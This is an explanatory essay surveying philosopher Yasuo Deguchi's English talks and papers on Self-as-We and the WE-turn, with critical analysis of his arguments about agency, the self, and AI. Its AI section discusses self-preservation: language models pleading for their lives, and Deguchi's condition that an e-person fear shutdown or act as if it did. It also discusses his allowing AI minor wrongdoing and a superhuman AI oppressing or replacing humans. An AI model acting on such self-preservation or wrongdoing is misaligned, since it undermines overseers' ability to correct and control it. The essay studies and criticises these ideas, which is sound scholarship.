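# Yasuo Deguchi's English-language talks and papers on Self-as-We

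## Who is Yasuo Deguchi, and where has he presented Self-as-We in English?

Yasuo Deguchi (born 1962) is a Japanese philosopher and a professor at Kyoto University. In his Self-as-We thesis, he argues that the self is a "we" to which the "I" belongs as one member. This "we" can include animals, tools, institutions, AI systems and the natural surroundings of an action, as well as people.

Deguchi has built a larger programme, the WE-turn, around the thesis. In "The WE-turn of Action: Principles" (2025), he defines it as a shift from the individual "I" to a "WE" that includes the "I". The shift applies first to the subject of bodily action, then to the self and values such as responsibility, rights, well-being and freedom. He wrote "we" in lowercase in his first English summary and adopted the capitals later.

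English-speaking audiences have encountered Self-as-We mostly through Deguchi's talks, which he has given abroad and online since 2018. Most of his writing on it has been published in Japanese.

### From statistics to Buddhist logic

Yasuo Deguchi studied philosophy at Kyoto University from his first degree through his doctorate, according to *Deguchi, Yasuo*, his entry in the university's researcher database. He also completed the required credits in the doctoral programme at the London School of Economics. He taught at the Nagoya Institute of Technology from 1998, returned to Kyoto in 2002 and became a full professor in 2015. In April 2024 he began a two-year term as dean of the Graduate School of Letters.

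His early work is in the philosophy of science, and much of it is about statistics. In 1998 he published a paper on W. V. Quine's account of science from the standpoint of statistics. He published "Randomise Doctors, Not Patients!" in 2001, and in 2003 he wrote on whether clinical trials of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, are ethical. He also published on Kant's philosophy of mathematics and on scientific realism, the question of whether the things theories describe really exist. He gave a talk called "When did electrons come into existence?" at the University of Melbourne in 2009.

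By then he had a second line of research. In November 2005 he spoke in Cambridge with Jay Garfield, a philosopher who works on Buddhism, and Graham Priest, a logician known for defending dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Their joint paper "The Way of the Dialetheist: Contradictions in Buddhism" appeared in *Philosophy East and West* in 2008. In July 2013 the three published six replies in the same journal, each to a different critic of the paper. They also edited *The Moon Points Back* (2015) with Koji Tanaka and wrote *What Can't Be Said* (2021) with Robert Sharf, both published by Oxford University Press.

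Deguchi calls this kind of work analytic Asian philosophy, which means reading Asian thinkers with the tools of analytic philosophy, especially formal logic. In September 2014 he gave a talk called "Welcome to Analytic Asian Philosophy" at two universities in Kolkata on consecutive days. By November 2017 he was introducing the field through the topic of the self, with a lecture on Dōgen, the thirteenth-century Zen master, and Kitarō Nishida, the founder of the Kyoto School of philosophy. Self-as-We grew out of that work, and its first audiences were largely people who already knew him from it.

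### The talks, 2018 to 2025

Kyoto University's database is the fullest record of the talks. Its dated entries stop at 20 April 2024, although the university updated the page in January 2026, so the evidence for later talks comes from event organisers. The table lists only some of the talks.

| Date | Title | Venue | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Aug 2018 | Self as We: Toward a Revival of East Asian Holistic Self | Conference for Contemporary Philosophy in East Asia (CCPEA) | Title |
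| 6 Oct 2018 | Self as We: Toward a Revival of East Asian Holistic Self | City University of New York | Title |
| 2 May 2019 | Self-as-We & Its Ethical Implications | Brussels | Video |
| 26 Sep 2019 | Self-as-We and Its Implications | Shandong University | Title |
| 3 Oct 2019 | Self-as-We and Its Implications | University at Buffalo | Title |
| 27 Nov 2019 | Self-as-We and its Implications | National Autonomous University of Mexico, Mexico City | Title |
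| 4 Sep 2021 | Discovery of 'incapable I' in Japanese Buddhism | Malaysian Philosophy Seminar | Title |
| 3 Mar 2022 | WE-turn in Japanese Buddhism: Cosmopolitan Philosophy | UC Berkeley, online | Title |
| 1 Aug 2022 | From Capability to Incapability | Mahidol University, online | Title |
| 19 Aug 2022 | WE-turn in Japanese Buddhism | International Association of Buddhist Studies congress, online | Title |
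| 7 Nov 2022 | From Fundamental Incapability to WE-turn | Osaka–Groningen webinar on "meta-science" | Related book chapter |
| 20 Mar 2023 | "WE-Turn" of Freedom to "WE-Standard" (title shortened; on AI and robots) | "Self and Infinity" workshop | Abstract |
| 8 Jun 2023 | WE-turn and Smartization of Community | Philosophy of technology conference, Tokyo | Title |
| 24 Jul 2023 | From WE turn to an Alternative Relationship between Humans and Artificial Persons | 17th Congress on Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science and Technology (CLMPST) | Title |
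| 24 Aug 2023 | WE-turn: An Engaging Humanities for the Contemporary Society | General assembly of the International Council for Philosophy and Human Sciences (CIPSH) | Title |
| 19 Oct 2023 | What is a Good Relationship between Humans and AI? | Joint seminar of Kyoto and EHESS, the Paris social science school | Title |
| 24 Oct 2023 | How Can Human Values Inform Technological Innovation? A Dialogue | Panel at Smith College | Title |
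| 10 Dec 2023 | We-Turn of Freedom and Its Political Consequences | CCPEA keynote | Title |
| 4 Feb 2024 | We-Turn and Its Social Implications | Kyoto workshop | Abstract |
| 20 Apr 2024 | Towards A multilayered Society of Values | Turin biennale / online | Title |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Not recorded | Swissnex "AI for Good" seminar, Osaka | Organiser's report |

The phrase "Self as We" first appears in a dated English title in August 2018, and a dozen talks had used it by the end of 2019. In 2018 Deguchi usually presented the thesis as the revival of an older East Asian idea. At the New York workshop on Dōgen, he spoke on two successive days, first on "Self as Anyone" and then on "Self as We". From March 2019 his titles mostly refer to "implications" rather than to East Asia. He gave talks under almost the same title in Shandong, Buffalo and Mexico City within about two months, and these appear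 to be versions of one lecture adapted for general philosophy audiences.

The Brussels lecture is the easiest of the 2018–19 talks to study because a video exists. According to its notice, Deguchi's *Self-as-We & Its Ethical Implications* was recorded at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel on "Thursday 2nd May", from 5 to 6.30 pm, in a series on world literature and philosophies. The notice omits the year, but the database lists it as 2019, when 2 May fell on a Thursday.

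Deguchi has no English titles between 20 February 2020 and 8 March 2021, the first year of the pandemic, though he spoke often in Japanese. In September 2020, at a Science Council of Japan forum on the meaning of life after COVID-19, he gave a talk whose Japanese title centers on "what one cannot do". The theme first appeared in his English titles in July 2021, as "incapability", at an online conference on nothingness. So he tried out the emphasis on human limits, which now opens his whole argument, on a Japanese public first.

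For the next year or so he presented incapability to English-speaking audiences chiefly as a discovery made in Japanese Buddhism. He spoke twice in 2021 on the "incapable I". That November he gave a keynote on incapability in *yūzū* or "fusion" *nembutsu*, the chanting of the Buddha's name in which each person's chanting benefits everyone else. The Berkeley talk of March 2022 is the first with "WE-turn" in an English title. His audiences that summer were very different. Kyoto University, on the website of Deguchi's Smart WE research project, describes the Mahidol talk as a special lecture for a "virtual mobility program". The Buddhist studies congress, where he presented with Yumiko Inukai and Hsun-mei Chen, is a meeting of specialists.

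In 2023 the advertised subject changed again, from Buddhism to AI, robots, smart communities and freedom, and the hosts now included philosophers of technology and an international council for the humanities. The change is easiest to see at CCPEA because the conference series is the same. Deguchi spoke there in 2018 on reviving the "East Asian Holistic Self", and his keynote in December 2023 was on the political consequences of the WE-turn of freedom. By this time "Self-as-We" no longer appeared in his English titles. It did appear in the name of a June 2023 workshop, "The Advocate meets the Critics", at which he defended the view. A second workshop followed on 17 June 2024, and Kyoto University's *活動報告* (activity report) describes it as a critical discussion of his paper on Self-as-We, with Inukai chairing for the second year running.

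These phases overlap. Deguchi spoke on sex robots at the City University of Hong Kong in June 2019, four years before AI became his regular theme, and he was still lecturing on Dōgen and time in March 2024. He mainly changed which side of his work he put in the title, and that seems to have depended a good deal on who invited him.

The German Research Foundation (DFG) held a symposium on ethics in information technology and robotics in Kyoto on 21 October 2024. The programme lists its language as English (DFG, 2024). According to DFG's *International Symposium on "Ethics in Information Technology and Robotics" in Kyoto*, Deguchi gave the opening address as dean and as co-chair of the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy, which brings philosophers and business leaders together.

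The other is the seminar "AI for Good", held by Swissnex, a Swiss network for research and innovation. Swissnex (2025) states that the seminar took place on 30 October 2025. It is sometimes dated 24 November 2025, but that is the date of the write-up Swissnex published afterwards. According to the write-up, the event was in Osaka. Deguchi had fifteen minutes in Swissnex's timetable, between a professor of informatics and the head of a language-learning company.

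### What exists in English

An English title in the database does not prove that Deguchi spoke English. In September 2023, for instance, he gave "We-turns: A Way of World Philosophy" at a Sino-Japanese philosophy meeting whose own theme the database records in Japanese. For Buffalo or Smith College there is little reason for doubt; for some of the Asian meetings the language is an open question. The entries contain slips too. The database gives the event of 4 February 2024 as "A World-based View of Personal Identity in the Zhuangzi". The programme, CAPE, Kyoto University's *WE-Issue and Its Social Implications* (2024), shows that this was the title of another speaker's paper. (CAPE is the university's Center for Applied Philosophy and Ethics.)

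Only the titles of most of the talks are available, so it is impossible to tell how much the argument changed from one audience to the next. Besides the Brussels video, there is a filmed conversation with Deguchi on the ethics of technology, which the telecommunications company NTT released in April 2023. The CAPE programme includes his abstract for the February 2024 talk. An abstract is also available for Deguchi's *"WE-Turn" of Freedom to "WE-Standard" for Ethics of AI and Robots*, which he calls a sequel to a keynote at an Osaka University symposium in August 2022. The keynote is probably the talk that the database lists in Japanese on 25 August 2022, for the launch of the Smart WE project. For the Swissnex seminar, there is only a short paragraph written by the organiser.

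Four English texts set out the philosophy directly. The oldest, *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life* (Deguchi, 2018), is a two-page summary for a Kyoto symposium on the mind and ways of living, held on 18 November 2018. The database lists his talk under a Japanese title, so the summary is probably an English digest of a lecture he gave in Japanese.

Deguchi published the first full-length argument five years later, in the chapter "From Incapability to We-turn" in *Meta-Science* (2023), an open-access volume edited by Zwitter and Dome. He had spoken under nearly the same title at the editors' webinar in November 2022. The chapter may well preserve much of that talk, though it is not a transcript.

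The remaining two are the "Principles" papers of 2025. "The WE-turn of Action" appeared in the journal *Open Philosophy*, in a special issue on Deguchi's project edited by Rein Raud of Tallinn University. According to a note at the head of the paper, the editors asked for it because Deguchi had until then published this philosophy "almost exclusively in Japanese", apart from keynote speeches around the world. This fits his Japanese publications, which include a three-part essay on Dōgen's view of the self in the journal *Shisō* and a 2023 book on AI as a close friend, neither of which has an English counterpart among these texts. The contributors to the special issue worked from drafts of the paper, so their criticism responds to a text written for them, and only indirectly to the lectures of the previous seven years. The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy paid for the paper's publication.

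"The WE-turn of Values" is 43 pages long and appears in an issue of Kyoto's *Journal of Philosophical Studies* to which Deguchi, Gabriel and Sugiyama each contributed a paper. Deguchi splits the system across the two "Principles" papers. The first covers only action, the self and the "I", and the second covers ethical goodness, responsibility, rights, well-being, freedom and the relation between humans and AI.

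## How does he argue that the self is a "we"?

Deguchi begins by asking who or what performs an ordinary bodily act, such as riding a bicycle. He answers that a whole system of people and things performs it, and then identifies the self with the performer. In 2018 he presented this idea as a way of looking at oneself, and he later turned it into a deduction.

### A thought experiment about agency

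In his 2018 summary, Deguchi starts from the usual picture, in which the self is an "I" and a "we" is several "I"s added together. In what he calls a thought experiment, he asks readers to treat the "we" as the indivisible unit instead. He hopes this will revive what he describes as the East Asian "holistic self", which is embodied, one with the universe and not divided from other people. He traces this self partly to the Buddhist idea of a "true self", which Nishida and other Kyoto School philosophers took up. He contrasts it with the "strong self" of early modern European philosophy, which inherited God's role of constituting the world. More recent philosophers have discussed a "weak self" without substance, identity or autonomy, and he thinks some versions of it come close to the holistic self.

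He then compares two "schemas", or ways of experiencing what one does. In the "I" schema, a person acts and is aware of acting. She hands parts of the work to her body or to a tool but remains the independent agent of her own share, and Deguchi thinks this can produce "a sense of inexorable solitude". In the "we" schema, the self is the whole multi-agent system, which entrusts the action to all its members. The "I" is just one member, which is "entrusted to do X" instead of doing X.

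Deguchi acknowledges that the shift from "I" to "we" matters from an ethical standpoint, "not for the sake of factual accuracy". He suggests that anyone who suffers from existential solitude try making it. This advice is hard to refute, since one can only try it and see whether it helps, but it gives no reason to think that the self really is a "we". A reader who feels no such solitude also has little reason to make the switch.

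### Why nobody rides a bicycle alone

By 2023 he had reasons to offer. He set them out in his chapter for the volume edited by Zwitter and Dome, and again, with fewer metaphysical commitments, in "The WE-turn of Action: Principles". In the 2025 paper, Deguchi argues roughly as follows:

1. No human individual can perform a somatic action (an action of the body) alone.
2. The doer of a somatic action is the agent that is both necessary and sufficient for it.
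3. The doer need not be aware of doing the action.
4. So the doer is a multi-agent system that includes the "I", in other words a "WE".
5. The self is the doer of somatic actions.
6. So the self is a "WE".

Deguchi's opening premise states what he calls a fundamental incapability, something no human can do however hard they try, like living forever. His example is riding a bicycle, which depends on more than the rider even though it looks like something people do by themselves. The rider must ride properly, but the tyres must also hold, the chain must stay on, and other people must build and maintain roads and signals. Others invented and improved the bicycle, and an industry makes and sells it. The rider also needs oxygen, air pressure and gravity. Some of the people involved are dead, many have no thought of helping a cyclist, and Deguchi allows that some may even want to get in the way.

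All these contributions must fit together. In the Zwitter and Dome chapter, he points out that the ride will not go smoothly if the parts around the tyres do not suit the road, even if everything else is in place. The multi-agent system is therefore the set of all the necessary agents, working in coordination. He gives the rider the central role and regards the members as equal only in that the action needs every one of them. He calls the system a "WE" because it includes an "I", and calls a system without one "THEY".

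In ordinary English, oxygen and roads are conditions under which somebody acts, not agents. But in 2023 Deguchi defined agents broadly enough to include them, as "intentional actors or causal effectors", and in 2025 he again counts agents that are "merely causal". He adds that it would not matter to him if agents turned out not to exist, provided the concept helps to explain actions. On so broad a definition, the claim that no one acts alone means little more than that every action has causes besides the person who acts, which nobody denies. For the argument to be interesting, those causes must share in the doing, and the premise about necessary and sufficient agents has to establish that they do.

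### Sumo and the doer

Deguchi finds that premise "fairly obvious" and illustrates it with sumo. One wrestler alone can manage only "one person sumo", a comic performance. Two wrestlers and a spectator are enough for a bout, but the spectator is unnecessary. The two wrestlers are both necessary and sufficient, so the doer is the pair.

The sumo example works because a bout is a contest between two people who both wrestle. In cycling, neither the road nor the inventor of the bicycle is cycling, so the sumo example is poor evidence that a bicycle ride has thousands of doers.

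A worse problem is that the wrestlers need gravity and oxygen as much as the cyclist does, as well as a ring and the people who worked out the rules long ago. By the standard Deguchi applies to cycling, then, the pair is not sufficient for sumo. If he leaves such things out as background, the pair is the doer, but he should then leave them out for cycling too, which makes the cyclist the doer, perhaps together with the bicycle. If he counts them, the doer of sumo is a vast system that includes gravity and the history of the sport, and the example loses the obvious answer that made it persuasive.

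In the Zwitter and Dome chapter, he avoids this inconsistency by supposing an action with exactly two necessary agents and an irrelevant third. But he then says that "each agent alone is not sufficient as a doer", which assumes that a doer has to be sufficient. This looks like the weakest step in the derivation, because someone who thinks the doer is whoever intends and guides the action would not accept it.

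### Who belongs to the "WE"?

Deguchi says that determining what belongs to a multi-agent system is simple, because an agent belongs if and only if the action needs it. Later in the same paper, he writes that no one can clearly determine where the boundary lies, because any line one draws will have a counterexample just outside it. The two statements are compatible if the rule is simple to state but hard to apply. He makes this point when he calls the boundary "ontologically determined but epistemologically vague", meaning that there is a fact about what belongs, but nobody can fully discover it.

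The rule itself is still unclear. If the shop that sold the bicycle had never opened, the rider would probably have bought one somewhere else, so the shop may be necessary to this exact ride but not to getting across town by bicycle. And if everything this exact ride depended on counts, the list goes back through the inventor's ancestors with no obvious place to stop, although Deguchi insists that these systems do not "extend indefinitely". In 2018 he held that the boundary of the "we" was partly open, that there was always some more remote agent, and that this openness made the self holistic. By 2025 he held instead that the system has a definite boundary, though no one can see it.

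One contributor to the *Open Philosophy* special issue offers some help by drawing on Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher who studied social groups. Tuomela distinguishes the "I-mode", in which people act as private persons, from the "we-mode", in which they act as members of a group with shared values. A doctor who puts on a white coat and joins an ambulance crew switches to the we-mode. The contributor extends this to things. A van becomes an ambulance when someone paints it and fits a siren, and its new role then limits what will happen to it. On this view, only what the situation has given a role in this way belongs to the system, so the other cars in rush-hour traffic do not belong, even though they affect how fast the ambulance gets through.

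This is a better test than necessity alone, because it gives a reason to limit what counts as part of the "WE". It would probably also shrink Deguchi's "WE" a great deal, since nobody has given oxygen or gravity a role in the bicycle ride.

### A doer without a mind

Deguchi needs doer-externalism, the premise that the doer need not be aware of doing the action, because a system of roads, riders and dead inventors has no mind. People usually know what they are doing, or can if they pay attention, and a critic may insist that any doer must be capable of this awareness. Deguchi doubts that arguments can convince someone who takes this as an axiom, so he instead tries to relieve what he calls an "externalism allergy" by placing two limits on his claim.

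Deguchi does not ascribe even rudimentary consciousness to the system. He does not want readers to take him for an animist who finds spirits in stones and old tools. To show that a system without consciousness can count as a doer, he turns to J. C. R. Licklider, an American computing pioneer. In 1960 Licklider predicted that a partnership of human brains and computers "will think as no human brain has ever thought". On Deguchi's reading, Licklider meant that the partnership itself would think, but did not suppose that it would be conscious.

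Deguchi admits that this does not prove externalism correct, only that someone far removed from animism has held it. But Licklider may not have held it either. People say that a company has decided something when they mean only that its managers did, and he may have been speaking just as loosely. His partnership also has two kinds of member in close contact, which is very different from a system that includes the atmosphere.

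The other limit is that only a system that necessarily includes a conscious member, and in particular a human, can be a doer. Without this, a typhoon would be the doer of a storm, and "action" would mean much the same as "causing something". (He leaves open whether an artificial being could take the conscious member's place.)

The contributor who draws on Tuomela thinks this restriction is a serious drawback for Deguchi. Jane Bennett and Mercedes Valmisa, two theorists who spread agency across people and things alike, require no human member. For Valmisa, everything that does something acts. Both deny that acting requires an intention, so they do not need to attribute minds to stones, and Deguchi's worry about animism does not apply to them. The contributor gives the example of a fruit tree whose fruit is eaten by animals, which drop the seeds elsewhere, where a new tree grows. From the tree's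 side, it has secured its offspring, and from the animals' side, they have found food. Neither account is more correct. A theory that requires a human in every system may describe human action well from the human point of view, but it leaves out the tree.

Deguchi requires a doer to include a conscious member because, if necessity and sufficiency were the only conditions, a typhoon would count as a doer. If everything that has effects were a doer, there would be no difference between an action and an event, and he wants to keep that difference. The contributor accepts part of this, since without the difference no one could say whether an action had succeeded or failed. Still, the requirement does not follow from anything else in the argument. If a conscious member is what turns a set of causes into a doer, it is natural to ask why that member is not the doer.

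### From doing to thinking, and to the self

Thinking and deciding need a body in working order, so Deguchi counts them as somatic actions and applies the same argument to them. He defends this further in the Zwitter and Dome chapter. Brain injuries, alcohol, breathing and posture all affect thought, and he generalises from such cases to the assumption that no mental activity is causally separate from the body. Thinking also depends on language, the media and other people's opinions. Deguchi counts these as members of the thinker, though many philosophers would call them only influences, and he changes Descartes's "I think" to "We think".

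The "I" keeps some privileges. It is the only member that always knows, at the time, that it is taking part, and the only one always present when a decision becomes final, though others may be there too. Deguchi believes that people mistake these privileges for sole authorship. The contributor who discusses the fruit tree doubts even the second privilege, because a falconer decides with skills he formed by working with hawks, so the hawks are in a sense present at the final moment too. Deguchi could probably accept this, as it makes the decision more collective. The contributor's larger complaint is that Deguchi analyses the "I" at a single moment, and so says too little about how past dealings with others have shaped it.

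To get from the doer to the self, Deguchi adopts an answer that he finds in cognitive science, that the self is the doer of somatic actions. He writes the result as

I ∈ WE = Self

where ∈ means "is a member of". He contrasts this with the position of the German philosopher Hegel, which he writes as I = WE = Self. Hegel, on this reading, equates the individual with the "WE". For Deguchi they are never the same, any more than a violinist is the same as an orchestra. The "I" is an essential member of the self, and he stresses that it does not dissolve into the whole.

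Deguchi's conclusion depends heavily on that definition of the self. In the Zwitter and Dome chapter, he mentions other accounts, including the view that the self is the subject of consciousness, and is willing to keep whatever in them fits with his own. But his "WE" is not conscious of anything, and the chapter compares it to a silent organ such as the liver. Someone who thinks of the self as the one who feels and remembers may conclude that he has described something else and named it "self". The self he describes is also short-lived, because a new "WE" forms for each action. A person who cycles to work and then makes coffee has belonged to two different selves.

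In Deguchi's account, the "I" is what lasts from one action to the next, and it has four layers. The lowest layer is itself a small multi-agent system, because the rider cannot perform even the rider's share of the action alone. That share takes muscles, nerves, bones, oxygen and ancestors. In the abstract of his March 2023 talk on AI and robots, Deguchi had already extended the incapability to such partial actions and called the members of a "WE" "infinitesimal agents".

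The next layer is the "I" of a single conscious experience. His model for this is pain, which presents the body as one thing, sharply separate from whatever is hurting it, and so helps animals escape. He thinks squid and octopuses have at least a prototype of this "I". A third layer connects such experiences over time, and he suggests it fails in people with depersonalization disorder. The last layer is the main character in the story a person tells about their own life.

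Deguchi calls the sharp, single "I" of pain a "natural illusion" because it hides the plural and blurry system underneath. He says other models of the "I" would also fit his theory, so an objection to the four layers would not refute his main argument.

### More than a thought experiment

The deduction commits Deguchi to much more than he claimed in 2018. In the Zwitter and Dome chapter he writes that if we accept his assumptions, we are "forced to approve conceptually or logically" of Self-as-We, whether or not we feel that we belong to one. In 2025 he calls the solitary actor "a contradiction in terms". These are claims about how things are, but he has also kept the more modest tone. He ends the 2023 chapter by saying that large questions such as "What is man?" allow only "more or less plausible proposals", and in 2025 he offers the multi-agent system as a "guideline" for living.

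A guideline can be useful without being true, but usefulness cannot make a contradiction in terms possible. Deguchi tries to reconcile the two through what he calls metaphysical minimalism. In 2023 he said the system was an abstract entity with causal power, like an ecosystem. He now takes no position on whether it is an abstract entity, a sum of its parts or simply a device for explaining actions. This keeps the theory open to philosophers of many kinds, but it is awkward for a theory of the self, because if the "WE" might be only an explanatory device, so might the self.

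His treatment of solitude has changed in the same way. In 2018 a person could try to ease it by switching schemas. In 2025 Deguchi writes that even someone without friends or family is never truly alone, because a "WE" of necessary agents surrounds them whenever they act. That is true by his definition of "WE", but the agents include things like oxygen and roads, which such a person already has, and being reminded of them would probably not be much comfort. The change of outlook was supposed to help, and a deduction alone does not change someone's outlook. Deguchi seems to recognise this, as he sets aside the question of how the "I" becomes aware of the "WE" from within. He says that it will need a further incapability, our inability to fully control the others on whom our actions depend.

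Two other contributors to the special issue think that Deguchi's minimalism leaves out something ethics needs. They compare him with Nishida, who also began from people as acting bodies and arrived at a holistic self, but who held that reality itself is contradictory, at once one and many, subjective and objective. They credit Deguchi with a starting point that readers can check against ordinary experience much more easily than Nishida's. But they object that the individual in Deguchi's system never really opposes the whole. None of the four layers is an "I" that could defy the "WE", as the autonomous person in Kant's ethics could. Nishida thought that obligation comes from this tension between individual and whole.

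Deguchi's minimalism is a partial answer to them. He avoids taking sides on metaphysics so that people with different views can use the theory, and a premise as strong as Nishida's would exclude many of them. That is a fair defence of his method, but the same two contributors also raise a simpler objection that doesn't depend on a theory of contradiction. Even if Deguchi is right that "WE" ride bicycles, people could still assign responsibility and rights to individuals, as they do now, because the causes of an action do not by themselves determine who should answer for it.

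In the Zwitter and Dome chapter, Deguchi bridges this gap with the standard idea that whoever acts is responsible. But that idea is plausible largely because people assume that doers know what they are doing, and doer-externalism drops that assumption.

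## What does he tell these audiences about AI and robots?

Deguchi's "WE" includes both the people and the machines that an action needs. Since 2023 he has drawn conclusions from this about how people should treat AI and what they should demand of it. He rejects both the common view that a machine exists only to serve its user and a future in which machines rule people.

### A different test for machines

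At a workshop in March 2023, Deguchi proposed a test for AI and robots that he calls the WE-standard. He offered it as an alternative to the "Verbeek Criterion", the rule that artifacts must not violate the autonomous freedom of individual humans. He attributes this rule to Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology. Verbeek is an odd choice of opponent, since he argues in the book Deguchi cites, *Moralizing Technology* (2011), that technologies always help shape what people choose, but many other people hold something like the rule.

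Deguchi denies that anybody decides alone, so he rejects the idea of freedom that assumes people do and redefines freedom as the "softening of WE". The WE-standard follows from this definition. By this standard, AI and robots are "equal partners or fellows" of human beings and must work with them to bring about a better, more "softened" "WE".

A robot can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose a household robot locks the drinks cabinet of a man who drinks too much. It fails the Verbeek Criterion because it overrides his choice, but it might pass the WE-standard if the family is better off. The Verbeek Criterion is also only a prohibition, so a machine can satisfy it by doing nothing, whereas it has to make an improvement to meet the WE-standard.

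In his abstract for the talk, Deguchi does not define "softened" or "better", or say whether a machine may override one member for the good of the rest. A passage from Deguchi's 2023 book on AI, quoted in English by a contributor to the *Open Philosophy* special issue, may help explain what he means. In it, he describes a bad "WE" as totalitarian, meaning that it is hostile to outsiders and puts too much pressure on insiders to conform. A soft "WE" would presumably be more open and put less pressure on its members. If so, the locked cabinet probably fails after all, though Deguchi does not say so.

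### Masters, slaves and the empty centre

He gave a fuller account in January 2024, in a keynote at a Tokyo symposium held by Kyoto University and the engineering company Hitachi. Hitachi reported on the event in English in *"We" Society of Humans and AI*. The exact wording may not be Deguchi's, because he probably spoke in Japanese and the English text looks like a translation of *人とAIの＜WE＞社会* (2024), the report in Hitachi's Japanese journal 日立評論.

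Deguchi began from environmental ethics. In the twentieth century its proponents attacked the "master-slave model", in which nature exists to serve humanity. He said hardly anyone has made the same complaint on behalf of machines. He thinks someone should, because a "WE" can be bad just as an "I" can. His standard example of a bad "WE" is a dictatorship, in which a small group occupies the centre and takes the benefits, and everyone else has to serve it. People who treat AI purely as a servant build the same kind of "WE".

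A good "WE" is therefore empty-centred, meaning that no member or group holds the centre. Some members may still stand nearer the centre than others, so they need not all be treated equally. Deguchi allows a cyclist, for example, to put her own interests before those of her bicycle. He described the AI of early 2024 as "sub-human", meaning that it lacked personhood however clever it was, and held that human interests should come before its own. He ruled out only a relationship in which one side does all the serving.

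It is hard to see how a cyclist could serve her bicycle in return. She can oil the chain and keep the bicycle out of the rain, but she does this so that she can keep riding it. Her care benefits the bicycle only if things can go well or badly *for* it, and Deguchi gives no reason to think they can.

### When would a machine be a person?

Deguchi said that if an AI with personhood emerged, people could no longer put their own interests first, and anything wrong to do to a human would be wrong to do to the AI. In the keynote, whose Japanese title appears in Hitachi's programme, he calls such an AI an *e-hito*, or e-person.

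He set two conditions for personhood. An e-person must be a moral agent, which for him means being capable of evil but trying to do right. A machine that could only act correctly would be a "moral vending machine". An e-person must also be aware that it could die, in the sense of irreversibly ceasing to function, and must either fear this or act as if it did.

The demand for a capacity for evil is awkward for anyone who wants AI to be safe. According to the same contributor to the special issue, Deguchi suggests in the 2023 book a "bad behavior filter" that blocks serious wrongdoing but allows minor wrongdoing. An AI with this filter would behave like a child who sometimes runs in the school corridor. The contributor objects that what counts as minor varies with politics and culture. Another problem is that the filtered AI is still a vending machine with respect to serious wrongs such as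 murder. Deguchi could reply that many decent people could not bring themselves to commit murder either, and nobody thinks less of them as moral agents. That seems right, but it weakens his reason for demanding a capacity for evil.

The phrase "act as if" is a bigger problem. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who dread death and plead for their lives. A model can reproduce such pleas whether or not anything is at stake for it. Its developers can also train it to stop, so two otherwise identical models could differ in personhood because one company thought the pleading was bad for its business. It is also unclear what would count as death for a program with thousands of identical copies.

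Deguchi's own remarks could support a stricter test. In the panel discussion after the keynote, he linked the importance of having a body to vulnerability, which he explained as pain, scarring and the fear of death. He and Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto, also pointed out that data leave out the struggles behind an author's words. Both remarks suggest that fluent talk about death is poor evidence of fear. But if he required real vulnerability, he would have to explain how anyone could detect it in a machine, which the "as if" clause lets him avoid.

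One could defend the clause by treating personhood as a status that people confer for practical reasons. Ohya (2024), in *AGI, Society, and Human Being*, distinguishes "essential" from "instrumental" personality when he asks whether the law could recognise a highly capable AI as a person. Companies are legal persons, and their status does not depend on whether they feel fear. But legal personality does not make dissolving a company as wrong as killing a human being. Deguchi says that an e-person has the same moral protection as a human, and for that it surely matters whether the fear is real.

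### Raising AI like a child

Deguchi acknowledged that an e-person far more intelligent than humans might oppress or replace them, though he suspects that people fear AI partly because they have treated machines as slaves and expect a revolt. He compared developing such AI to raising children. Parents know that their children will one day be stronger than they are, but few decide against having children for that reason. They try to raise people who will not abuse their parents or the weak. Likewise, he argued, people need to create "learning environments and ecosystems" that produce powerful AI with no wish to oppress anyone.

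The analogy leaves out much of what makes raising children fairly safe. Children grow up slowly, and parents already know roughly what kind of creature they are raising. A child who turns out badly also faces millions of adults of about the same strength. None of this is necessarily true of AI, which a company can copy and sell as soon as it works.

Deguchi attached a condition that takes some account of this. He said that if people fail to create such environments, they would be wise to hold back from building AI with "personhood or cognitive capabilities beyond human beings". The "or" means that the condition covers a system with superhuman intelligence even if nobody regards it as a person. By late 2026 AI had proved major mathematical results that had long been open, so the condition already applies in at least one field. Deguchi gave no way to tell whether an environment is good enough,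 so a developer can always claim that its own is.

### The fellowship model

His most detailed account is *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The proper relationship between humans and AI"), a set of about 90 slides in Japanese for a study group at Japan's communications ministry. The slides are undated, but they are paper 5-2 of a meeting, and the ministry's secretariat dated paper 5-1 of the same meeting 4 August 2026. The study group is looking ahead to about 2050. According to the ministry's plan, one of the group's aims is to separate what people may leave to technology from what they should do themselves.

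Deguchi mostly wants people and AI to do things together. The fellowship model is his name for the relationship that suits an empty-centred "WE". Under this model, neither side may make the other serve it one-sidedly. He also says that AI must refuse to help users who want to promote dictatorship, social inequality or a bad kind of human-centredness, and that its makers must design it to do so.

Deguchi holds that humans keep the final say over their own decisions, and he now defines autonomy as this right instead of as deciding alone. A person may reach a decision jointly with an AI, as people do with relatives and colleagues, but the AI violates that right if it has brainwashed, controlled or addicted the person. This definition restores much of the protection for individuals that the 2023 abstract seemed to give up. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations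 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Deguchi agrees that humans should have the final say, but not that control should run only one way.

Some of what he asks of AI is practical and would make sense to many people who have never heard of the WE-turn. He objects to short-video feeds that encourage short-sighted behaviour, and to chatbots that keep users talking until they lose interest in other people. In his view, a good chatbot would sometimes tell a user to ask someone else directly. He also wants AI to encourage what he calls mutual grooming, by analogy with Japanese macaques. Among people, this includes kind words, shared meals and singing together. He hopes it will calm those who are about to violate someone's rights before anyone has to use force.

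### Does a necessary machine have rights?

In the slides, Deguchi tries to give the argument missing from the bicycle example. He argues that every member of a "WE" has a duty to make it better. "Active agents" have moral awareness and will, and so far only humans qualify. "Passive agents", such as animals, stones and present-day AI, have only the duty to be used well. Because passive agents have this duty, he counts them as moral agents. He then holds that every moral agent deserves moral consideration, and that basic moral consideration should take the form of rights.

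The argument's mistake is the idea that a thing can have a duty to be used well. If a thief escapes on a stolen bicycle, only the thief has done wrong. A duty that its bearer can neither keep nor break is really somebody else's. Being necessary to an action doesn't give a thing a duty either, since a crowbar may be necessary to a burglary.

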